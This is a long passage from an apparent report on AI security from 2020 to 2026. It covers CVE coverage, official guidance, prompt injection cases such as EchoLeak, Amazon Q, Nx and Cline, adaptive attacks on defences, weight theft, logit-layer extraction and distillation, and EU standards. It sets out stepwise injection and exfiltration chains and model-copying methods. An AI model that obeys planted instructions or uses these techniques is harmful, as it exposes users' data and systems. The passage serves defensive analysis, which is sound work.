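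The comparison fails on repair, because a web developer can prevent SQL injection with well-known coding methods, and nothing comparable exists for adversarial inputs. Assigning the flaw to the application therefore makes application developers responsible for a problem they can reduce but can't remove, and it relieves the companies that make models, including NVIDIA, of that responsibility. Even so, NVIDIA is right that a number shared by every neural network would not help anyone decide what to do.

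The people who run CVE tend to take the same view. At the end of 2024, the CVE Program's minutes (2024) recorded a plan to survey the community on which AI issues were "CVE-able". By October 2025, a working group had drafted a guide for makers of AI products. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), the group held that most problems arise in the applications rather than the models, and wanted to clarify when cases of prompt injection should get a CVE number.

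One flaw numbered in August 2026, which appears in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, is an example of what now qualifies for a number. A crafted prompt could get an Amazon toolkit for AI agents to run code without asking the user for consent. Although the attack goes through a language model, users could remove the flaw with an ordinary software update, to version 0.8.5.

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. About 1.57% concerned AI. Ordinary flaws in the software around AI made up 1.05% of all entries, and attacks on the AI itself made up 0.52%, or roughly 670 entries. The 0.52% figure is rough, because wrongly sorting one entry in 200 would be enough to create or erase that whole group. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) counts 312,868 security-related discussions on two sites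 where developers share AI models and code, and fewer than 0.1% had a CVE number. Many discussions may concern the same flaw, or none, but the gap between the number of discussions and the number with a CVE is very wide.

Other lists have not filled this gap. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, had 40 public vulnerability entries at the time, all from 2022 and 2023. In July 2026, the CVE Program held a forum on AI for which more than 700 people registered, but its subject was AI tools that find flaws in ordinary software (CVE Program, 2026).

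### What official bodies asked for

Governments and their advisers began publishing advice within weeks of the Threat Matrix's release. In December 2020 CSET published *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers by Andrew Lohn. He warned that using machine learning means accepting new vulnerabilities, and that a new defence may give only a short-lived advantage. He thought protection was more likely to come from the system around the model, for example from a second sensor or a person who can overrule the model. Officials could recommend such measures even though defences for the models themselves kept failing.

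The same month ENISA, the EU's cyber-security agency, published a threat landscape for AI. It concentrated on the security of AI systems, which it separated from the use of AI for defence and by criminals. It listed what could go wrong at each stage of an AI system's life, from the decision to build it through data collection and training to maintenance. For planners this was a great advance on the EU's Cybersecurity Act of the year before, which had not mentioned AI among its goals. But the list also included accidents, power cuts and legal trouble, and gave readers little help in deciding what to deal with first.

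ENISA's second report, *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (December 2021), was more practical. It matched threats such as poisoning and evasion with protective measures. Some were standard security practice, such as controlling access and checking suppliers, and others were specific to machine learning, such as adversarial training. ENISA admitted that many of these measures lacked in-depth testing and that some would make models perform worse.

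Congress had set up the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to advise it. In its final report of March 2021, the commission wrote that, with rare exceptions, protecting AI systems had been "an afterthought". It wanted government agencies to adopt a framework of threats to AI, much like the one Microsoft and MITRE had just produced. It also suggested that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies share AI red teams, because so few people had the skills.

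The commission formed its own view of the government's AI projects, but relied on Microsoft's interviews with 28 organisations for its view of companies. Its judgement and Microsoft's paper should therefore not count as two independent findings.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published its principles for the security of machine learning in August 2022. It advised developers to learn how attackers think, check where data and models come from, and consider how much they reveal about a system. It also advised organisations to monitor how people use a model and to take particular care if the model keeps learning after release, as Tay was supposed to do. The NCSC intended the principles as guidance to apply with judgement rather than as a checklist or a way of grading products.

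None of these documents obliged companies to do anything. The American commission could only make recommendations, and ENISA's reports and the NCSC's principles were advisory. The European Commission had proposed an AI law in April 2021 that would require high-risk systems to resist attacks, but it was still a draft.

There is also little sign that organisations followed the advice voluntarily. The official bodies did not publish figures on how many used it. Surveys of practitioners in those years found few with a specific defence in place, though some of the surveys came too early to show any effect. Someone who wanted to protect a model in the autumn of 2022 could find a catalogue of attacks, free testing tools and several sets of official guidance, nearly all of it about models that classify things or predict numbers.

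## Attacks reach language models and agents in everyday use (2022 to 2026)

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and within months companies were connecting language models to search engines, inboxes and code. Attackers of older models usually had to calculate a misleading input or get at the training data, but language models take instructions in ordinary sentences, so people without technical skills can try to attack them.

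### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model reads a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly predicts what should come next. For example, when a customer asks an email assistant a question, the software fetches a few emails that look relevant, joins them with the question and the instructions written by the company that built the assistant, and passes the combined text to the model. Developers usually label the parts, and model makers train their models to give the company's instructions priority, but the labels are also text in the same sequence.

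Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, rank the three kinds of input by authority, with the developer's instructions first, the user's second and outside content last. They found that nothing in current models enforces this ranking. Databases, by contrast, let a programmer send the command and the customer's data separately, which is the standard way to prevent SQL injection.

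Prompt injection exploits the lack of separation between instructions and data in language models. It differs from jailbreaking, where the attacker is usually the user. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which the instructions are in outside content, such as a web page, a document or a code repository, that the application later feeds to the model. The attacker never interacts with the model directly, and the user is the victim.

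Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, one of the company's language models, gives an example with email. It unfolds like this:

1. The attacker sends an email with hidden text that asks for the last month of internal messages to go to a certain address.
2. The user asks an AI agent to summarise the inbox.
3. The software puts the attacker's email into the model's input, next to the user's request.
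4. The model mistakes the planted sentence for part of its task and calls the tool that sends mail.
5. The mail server receives a valid request from the user's own account and forwards the messages.

The attacker has stolen no password, and every program has worked as its makers intended. The damage depends on the agent's permissions. As Natanzi and Tang point out, the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can change a database. The attack is also easy to repeat, because one email sent to a thousand inboxes can reach every agent that summarises those inboxes.

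### From a joke on Twitter to a flaw in Microsoft 365

In September 2022 the data scientist Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which he asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the model's directions and write a taunt instead, and the model wrote the taunt. On 12 September the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" on his blog, after SQL injection. That week Twitter users also took over a bot that promoted remote work and got it to accept blame for the Challenger disaster. The security company Preamble had privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May.

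In February 2023, "Not what you've signed up for", a paper by Kai Greshake and colleagues, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a language model will read. Microsoft's Bing Chat could read the web page open in the user's browser, so the researchers hid instructions on a page in text too small to see. Bing Chat then tried to talk the user into revealing personal information. The researchers kept the pages on their own computers so that no real user would come across them. In test applications built on GPT-4, they also showed that an email containing planted instructions could make an assistant forward those instructions to the user's contacts, and that a short planted instruction could make a model fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

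EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the company Aim Security made public in June 2025, brought the idea to one of the most widely used office products. Copilot answers questions from an organisation's emails and documents. The attack worked in these steps:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email whose instructions seem to address the human reader and never mention an AI. Microsoft's injection filter lets it through.
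2. The employee later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The attacker can make this likelier by writing a long email that touches on many subjects.
3. Following the email, Copilot takes the most sensitive information it can see and puts it into the web address of an image. It writes the link in an unusual format that Microsoft's link filter does not recognise.
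4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. The browser allows only certain websites, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list, which passes the data on.

The employee does not have to click on anything or even open the email. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE number and a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, repaired it on its own servers and said that no customer had been affected. The injection made Copilot follow the attacker's instructions, but the data left through gaps in link handling and browser rules. These are familiar web-security problems, which Microsoft could repair without first building a model immune to prompt injection.

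### Malicious cases and demonstrations

As far as anyone has shown, EchoLeak was only a demonstration. In another demonstration, in August 2025, Israeli researchers used a poisoned calendar invitation to make Google's Gemini switch off the lights and open the shutters in a flat. There are fewer cases of outsiders acting without permission, and most of the better documented ones involve tools for programmers.

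In July 2025 someone submitted a change to the public code of the Amazon Q extension, a coding assistant, and a badly configured build system let the change into the official release. It contained a prompt telling the agent to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources. Programmers had installed the extension more than 900,000 times. Amazon said that an error in the added code had stopped it from running and that no customer lost anything. The intruder told the news site 404 Media that the aim was to embarrass Amazon.

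On 26 August 2025 attackers published infected versions of Nx, a popular tool for building software. These versions stayed online for several hours. The malware looked for AI coding agents on the victim's computer, including Claude and Gemini, and instructed them to search for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets with their permission checks switched off. It then published what it found. Researchers later counted more than a thousand valid GitHub access tokens in the stolen data. The malware was already running on the machine, so it did not need prompt injection to get in, but it could use an agent that the victim had installed and trusted to do the searching.

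A case from February 2026 was closer to the textbook attack. The makers of Cline, another coding agent, sorted users' problem reports with an AI system whose prompt included each report's title. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a carefully worded title could make the system run commands, which an attacker could use to try to obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. About a week after he published this, someone used a stolen credential to release an unauthorised version that also installed OpenClaw, the open-source agent. Around 4,000 people downloaded it in about eight hours. The damage was slight because OpenClaw is not malware, but the attacker could have used the same access to distribute malware.

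Other attackers try to make AI systems favour them, without breaking into anything. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 scientific manuscripts, by authors at 14 institutions, that contained hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably. One author defended the instructions as a trap for reviewers who let AI do their work. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that 31 companies had put hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking a button opened the user's AI assistant with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts in 60 days, but that count does not measure how often they worked.

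Criminals have also targeted the add-ons that give agents their abilities. The firm Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons for OpenClaw in early 2026 and judged 341 of them malicious, most of them made to install software that steals passwords.

In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens from Drift, a sales chatbot, and used them to copy customer records from more than 700 organisations. The tokens worked because those organisations had given the chatbot access to their data. This was probably the most damaging incident involving an AI product in this period, although the attackers did not trick a model.

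The cases show that outsiders attack deployed AI systems and that agents' permissions are a large part of what attracts them. They don't show that prompt injection causes losses comparable to those from phishing or stolen passwords. A low count of injection cases is weak evidence either way, because an agent that forwards a file for an attacker leaves much the same trace as one that forwards it for its user.

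### Lowering the odds

One kind of defence is meant to make attacks succeed less often. Developers word the model's instructions more firmly, add a filter that checks incoming text for planted commands, or train the model on examples of injections so that it learns to ignore them.

Suppose such a defence stops 99% of attempts and that the attempts are independent of one another. The chance that all of $n$ attempts fail is $0.99^n$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

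$$1 - 0.99^n.$$

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% attack success rate in one of Anthropic's tests and calls it a "meaningful risk". If each attempt independently succeeds at that rate, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, or 63%, after 100, and 99% after 459. The attacker can also target many victims instead of trying one repeatedly. If an agent with this failure rate summarises 1,000 inboxes, a malicious email sent to all of them would succeed in about ten on average.

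Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The actual rates are probably lower because some situations are much harder to attack than others, so after many failures another attempt is less likely to succeed than the first. A real attacker may also learn from failures, which would raise the success rate.

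In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published "The Attacker Moves Second", a paper on how much difference learning makes. They examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Three relied on special prompts, three on training and four on filters. The other two relied on a check hidden from the attacker, such as running the model a second time without the user's request to see whether it still takes the same action.

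Most of these defences had reported success rates near zero against fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues let the attacker adapt to each defence. Depending on the test, the attacker followed the model's gradients, trained another language model by rewarding it for successful attacks, or had a model write variations of an attack and keep the best. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, though one filter, PIGuard, held the rate to 71%. The researchers also held a contest with a $20,000 prize, and its more than 500 participants together beat every defence they faced.

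The researchers gave their automated attackers plenty of computing power and feedback, which a criminal attacking an unfamiliar product may lack. Even so, the defences failed in the same way as those for image classifiers had in 2017 and 2018, and Nicholas Carlini worked on both the earlier research and this paper. Realistic tests of defences are also scarce. Zhou and colleagues coded 120 studies of language models offered as services and found that researchers had tested defences on real commercial services less than half as often as they had tested attacks.

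### The companies' own figures

Some makers of language models now publish the results of prompt-injection tests in system cards, the reports they issue with new models, but customers can hardly compare the results. According to VentureBeat, in the spring of 2026 Anthropic published results for four kinds of agent, OpenAI for one, and Google none for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI published more results in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions of the model, failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat. When the attack was in content that an agent was processing, the average failure rate was 3.77%, and the best version's rate was 2.94%.

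The fullest account is in the card for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic published on 1 September 2026. It used a fixed benchmark from Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. The success rate was 9.2% against the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% against most others.

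Fixed benchmarks overstate a model's security as they age. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Anthropic's Opus 5, released earlier in the year, scored 2.0% on an earlier edition of this benchmark and 0% in 129 browser scenarios. By September, Gray Swan had new scenarios and attacks, and the same model scored 4.8%. Some of the rise may come from other changes to the test.

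Anthropic itself warns that fixed tests can give "a false sense of security", and it also used attackers that adapt. These are its results for Fable 5.1:

| Task | Successful attempts without injection safeguards | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios breached despite safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
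| Controlling a computer screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The attacker had 200 attempts at each coding or screen scenario and ten at each browser scenario. In the first three rows, Gray Swan's attacker had practised on the test scenarios themselves, which few real attackers can do. Professional testers had developed the browser attacks against an older model, and nobody adapted them to Fable 5.1, so the zero in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Success rates also depended heavily on the attacker. In the coding scenarios, 2.68% of the earlier attacker's attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, compared with 90.93% of the stronger attacker's.

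All of the stronger attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came through a different model. Anthropic runs a filter for dangerous requests about hacking, and requests that trigger it go to an older model, Opus 4.8. This happened in about 64% of cases, and judging from the figures, the attack then worked roughly nine times in ten. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Fable 5.1 may still be vulnerable, since the filter may well have diverted the most aggressive requests. Natanzi and Tang argue that separate defences rarely combine well, and here a safeguard against one danger sent users to a model that was more vulnerable to another. Anthropic says it is working on this interaction.

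Progress in defending models that control a screen looks more solid. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 an attacker breached Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts, and in 57.1% with safeguards on. Those percentages are consistent with 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. In September, the figure for Fable 5.1 was 2 of 14. However, 14 scenarios is a small sample, and the attacks may have changed in between.

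Later models continued to improve at resisting prompt injection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all its injection tests, though Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models tested. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) described gains in Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model. But a lower attack success rate does not guarantee safety, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

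### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

The other kind of defence limits what an attack can do if it succeeds, on the assumption that some will. The simplest versions are to give an agent fewer permissions or to have a person approve risky actions. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, is a rule of thumb that an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted content, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. The inbox-summarising agent in Anthropic's example has all three. If it could not send mail, the planted instruction could do little harm.

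The rule makes agents less useful, since many people want an agent that can read their mail and answer it. In March 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, a design meant to keep all three abilities under control. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. One model sees only this request, not the meeting notes, and writes a short program to find the notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document, and send it. A second model reads the notes and extracts the two items, but it has no tools and cannot change the program. An instruction hidden in the notes therefore cannot add a step, such as deleting files.

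It could still supply a false address for Bob. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before the program sends anything, ordinary software checks these records against a set of rules. If the address came from notes that an outsider could have edited, and the document is confidential, the software blocks the message or asks the user. No language model takes part in that check, so persuasive wording cannot influence it.

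The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking and travel tasks. In the revised version of their paper, it completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive. The proof covers only what the rules forbid, and someone has to write those rules. Users who receive too many approval requests will start to agree without reading them. CaMeL also does not stop planted text from making a summary false, because its rules cover only tools and data.

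Microsoft has developed a related system, FIDES. According to PYMNTS, it controls the flow of information to prevent indirect prompt injection "deterministically", meaning that the protection does not depend on a model's judgement.

Designs of this kind can remove the benefit of repeated attempts seen in the 63% example. If the agent has no means of sending a document to a stranger, a hundred attempts achieve no more than one. A better filter only makes the attacker try more often, so it is worth having mainly in addition to such limits. However, designers have to know in advance what an agent should be allowed to do, and this is hardest for the general-purpose agents that companies advertise most.

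### Stealing and copying models

As language models became expensive to train, they became worth stealing. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, hold nearly everything its maker paid for. A thief who has the weights can run the model without paying and remove its safety training.

In May 2024 the research organisation RAND published "Securing AI Model Weights", by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It describes 38 ways of getting at the weights, from bribing an employee to exploiting unknown software flaws, and defines five security levels by the attacker that each should keep out:

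| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | Several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | One professional hacker | Several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experts for months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state agency | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

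RAND thought companies could not yet reach the highest level and would need government help to do so. The recommended measures are mostly established security practice: keeping few copies of the model, giving few people and programs access to them, and testing the defences with a red team. Another measure is to limit how fast data can leave the network, which works because model files are so large. If a model takes up a terabyte and the network lets out only one megabyte a second, copying it takes more than 11 days, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic introduced a limit like this in May 2025 as one of more than 100 security controls, but said the controls were not meant to stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

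The known cases are less dramatic than the attacks covered by RAND's upper levels. Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the internet in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with selected researchers, so somebody with permission probably passed it on. No maker of a leading closed model has publicly confirmed the theft of its complete weights, but this is only mildly reassuring because secret copying can go unnoticed.

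Attackers can copy a model by querying it, without breaking into any system. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, list this among eleven known types of attack, along with stealing the hidden prompts that developers write for their applications. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues could solve for every number in a small model. That is not feasible for a model with hundreds of billions of numbers, but attackers can still copy part of one. "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model", published by Carlini and colleagues in March 2024, describes an attack that recovers a model's last layer.

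That layer turns an internal list of $d$ numbers, $h$, into a score for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary:

$$z = W h,$$

where $W$ is a table with $V$ rows and $d$ columns. $V$ may be 100,000 and $d$ only a few thousand. An attacker who sends many different queries and collects the scores can place the resulting lists $z$ side by side in a large table. Because each list is a combination of the same $d$ columns of $W$, the table has only $d$ independent directions however many queries go into it. Counting them reveals $d$, a detail that companies keep secret, and the directions themselves give $W$ up to a change of coordinates. For two of OpenAI's smaller models this cost less than $20. OpenAI and Google then restricted the details their services returned, the same remedy that had been available to Proofpoint.

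Rivals have a simpler option called distillation, in which they put many questions to a strong model and train their own model on the answers. The new model imitates the strong model's behaviour but has different weights. Companies routinely distil their own models, but the main American suppliers forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the Chinese company DeepSeek was still trying to copy its models in this way. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek, based on network addresses, account details and information from other companies. Anthropic said that MiniMax had redirected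 almost half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The three companies did not immediately answer reporters' questions. DeepSeek had replied to an earlier version of the charge in 2025, during the review of its paper in *Nature*. It said that its R1 model had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but that web pages in its training data might contain text those models had written. Other critics, including Elon Musk, who runs a competitor, called the complaint hypocritical. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

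Outsiders cannot check the attribution because Anthropic has not released the underlying records, but they can more easily judge the volume. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, 16 million exchanges come to 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many. Sixteen billion tokens is too few to build a model from scratch, but plenty to teach an existing model particular skills, such as programming or using tools. DeepSeek's share was less than 1% of the total, which could hardly have made much difference to its models.

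Defending against this is difficult because each query looks like ordinary use. A supplier can look for thousands of accounts that behave alike, but customers also reach models through resellers, which hide their identities. Restricting answers also affects honest customers. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, highlighted a passage in the June 2026 card for Fable 5 in which Anthropic said it limited the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing advanced language models. The objection is that a customer who gets a poor answer may be unable to tell a deliberate restriction from an ordinary mistake.

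### Which explanations for the neglect survived

By 2026, an organisation that used AI agents could no longer leave attacks on them out of its security plans because such attacks didn't happen. The Nx and Cline attacks had real victims, so it was hard to call them "futuristic", as a security analyst had described such attacks to Microsoft in 2020. Given the losses known so far, a company could still rank them below phishing.

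The gap between professions also became a weaker excuse, because anyone can understand an email that tells an assistant to forward messages, without the mathematical training needed to read a paper on gradient descent. EchoLeak passed through mail filters, links and browser rules that security teams already managed, so it fitted their existing procedures and received a CVE number, a severity score and a fix. Those procedures still provide no good remedy for the underlying problem, which is the model's tendency to follow planted text.

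Models still have no dependable defence, as tests with adaptive attackers show. But regulators and security managers can require definite limits on what an agent may do, and official guidance on agents has begun to take this approach.

The pressures on buyers and suppliers have changed least. Suppliers compete to offer agents with more access, which makes a successful injection more damaging. Some now publish test results that buyers can ask about, but the tests differ in their attackers, tasks and numbers of attempts, so even a diligent buyer can't tell which supplier's agent is safer.

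## Governments move from advice to standards and law (2023 to 2026)

Buyers who cannot compare suppliers' test results might instead ask whether a product meets an official standard, but at the start of 2023 hardly any such standards existed for AI security. By December 2026 there were joint international guidelines, a European standard, several American reference documents and a European law, though the most relevant part of that law had not yet taken effect.

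### Joint guidelines from 18 countries

On 27 November 2023, Britain's NCSC and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. Agencies from 16 other countries joined them, including the rest of the G7, Chile, Nigeria and Singapore.

The agencies wrote mainly for companies that provide AI systems, including those that build on someone else's model. They advised these providers to work out how an attacker might target a system before building it, to keep track of its data, models and prompts, and to protect the model's weights. Providers should release a system only after security tests such as red teaming, and should then monitor its inputs for signs of attack. Interviewers had found that providers and customers each assumed the other had dealt with the security risk. The agencies advised providers to take responsibility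 for their customers' security, because customers often cannot see enough of a model to protect it themselves.

The guidelines were voluntary, and they matter mainly because of who wrote them. The agencies that advise organisations on defending their networks were now treating attacks on models as part of their own job, instead of leaving them to defence research and AI policy. In May 2025, several of these agencies published advice on protecting the data used to train AI. They warned that some large training sets are lists of web addresses for images, so an attacker who buys an expired domain can replace the images that were stored there.

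### An American order that lasted less than 15 months

President Biden had used stronger powers a month before the joint guidelines. His executive order of 30 October 2023 relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies to tell the government if they were training a model with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. They had to report who held the model's weights, how they guarded those weights, how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers, and what their red teams had found.

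This requirement was binding, but it applied to a handful of companies at most. They only had to report on their protection, so a company with weak protection complied as long as it described that protection accurately. The order also assigned work to other parts of the government. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security issued guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure that dealt separately with attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or use of AI.

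President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A proposed rule that would have made the reports quarterly was never adopted.

NIST's technical work continued. In June 2025 another executive order required the defence, homeland security and intelligence authorities to include flaws in AI software in their ordinary procedures for handling vulnerabilities by 1 November. The order binds only those agencies. The following month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for AI systems that can warn of data poisoning and adversarial examples. The plan also called for public bodies and private companies to include AI in their existing incident response. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presents that passage as the basis for NIST's later work.

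California partly replaced the federal reporting duty with a law that took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models and to report certain critical incidents to the state.

### A British code becomes a European standard

The British government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI on 31 January 2025. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal and divide the work among developers, the organisations that operate a system, and those who look after its data. The code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, so a company can check its own compliance.

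Several of the requirements fill gaps that Microsoft's interviewers had noted in 2020. Organisations must train their staff in threats specific to AI and have recovery plans that cover attacks on models. They must also be able to restore a known good version of the system, for example as the first step in repairing a poisoned model.

ETSI, a European standards organisation for telecommunications and digital technology, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025. In January 2026 it announced a full European Standard, EN 304 223, with the same 13 principles. A European Standard has more authority than a specification because national standards bodies must approve it. Companies still have to follow it only if a contract or law requires it.

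Buyers who are unsure what security to require of an AI system can ask suppliers to meet EN 304 223. The standard covers ordinary chatbots and office assistants as well as dangerous uses, and public authorities could already require it in tenders. It requires suitable tests but lets suppliers choose how to test, so the results may still be hard to compare.

### NIST's terms, controls and profile

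NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in January 2024 and revised it in March 2025. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal (such as making a system useless, making it give wrong answers or extracting private data), by what the attacker knows and can reach, and by the stage at which the attack happens. The revised edition treats models that classify or predict separately from models that generate text and images, and adds prompt injection for the latter. The taxonomy is not binding, but it gives regulators, suppliers and customers shared definitions of terms such as "poisoning" to use in contracts.

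NIST's Apostol Vassilev, who co-wrote the taxonomy, said at its launch that the theoretical problems of securing AI algorithms remained unsolved. He added, "If anyone says differently, they are selling snake oil."

In August 2025 NIST proposed "control overlays" for five cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. US federal agencies choose their security measures from a NIST catalogue of controls, such as rules on who may log in and what a system must record. An overlay picks out the controls that matter for one kind of system and explains how to adapt them. Federal agencies have to use the catalogue, so the overlays may influence them more than most NIST advice does, but private companies are free to ignore them.

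NIST published a draft cyber-security profile for AI in December 2025. It builds on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary list of security goals that many companies already use. For example, a company that keeps a list of its software would add its models, data sets and agents. The draft treats securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI as separate subjects, which American cyber-security planners had rarely done before.

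### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the clearest case of a government turning research on adversarial machine learning into a legal duty. Most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include AI that keeps certain regulated products safe (Annex I) and AI for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control (Annex III).

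In the wording given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers need measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" a list of attacks:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a ready-made component used in training;
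- adversarial examples;
- confidentiality attacks, which would include membership inference.

The list ends with "model flaws" in general and does not mention prompt injection, which is unsurprising because the Commission drafted most of this text in 2021. The general duty still seems to cover prompt injection, because a planted instruction is an outsider's attempt to alter what the system does.

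Article 15 of the EU AI Act sensibly requires more than prevention. Nobody knows how to prevent adversarial examples, but a provider that cannot prevent every attack can still detect some and limit the damage. This breadth also makes the requirement vague. A company building a model to dose Warfarin, for example, cannot tell from Article 15 what share of false records the model has to withstand. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, examines the provision legally and technically and finds shortcomings that standards and benchmarks will have to fix.

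European standards bodies were supposed to supply those details. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard, one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

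The cyber-security standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft when CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) went out to national members for comment in May. The summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* repeats Article 15's list of attacks almost word for word and adds that the standard will provide objective criteria for technical decisions. Companies are waiting for these criteria. EN 304 223 is not a substitute, because following it does not bring the same legal benefit.

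### When Article 15 applies, and to what

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. With a month to go, the EU put it off. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, gives the late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as the reasons. The law firm Cooley dates its entry into force to 27 July, six days before the original deadline. The new dates are:

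| Kind of high-risk system | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Many existing systems will remain exempt for longer. If a company sells one unit of a credit-scoring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting Article 15, as long as it does not significantly change the design. This rewards companies for leaving old designs unchanged, which could discourage security improvements. Under the 2026 regulation, the Act also no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the separate law on machines, to apply by August 2028.

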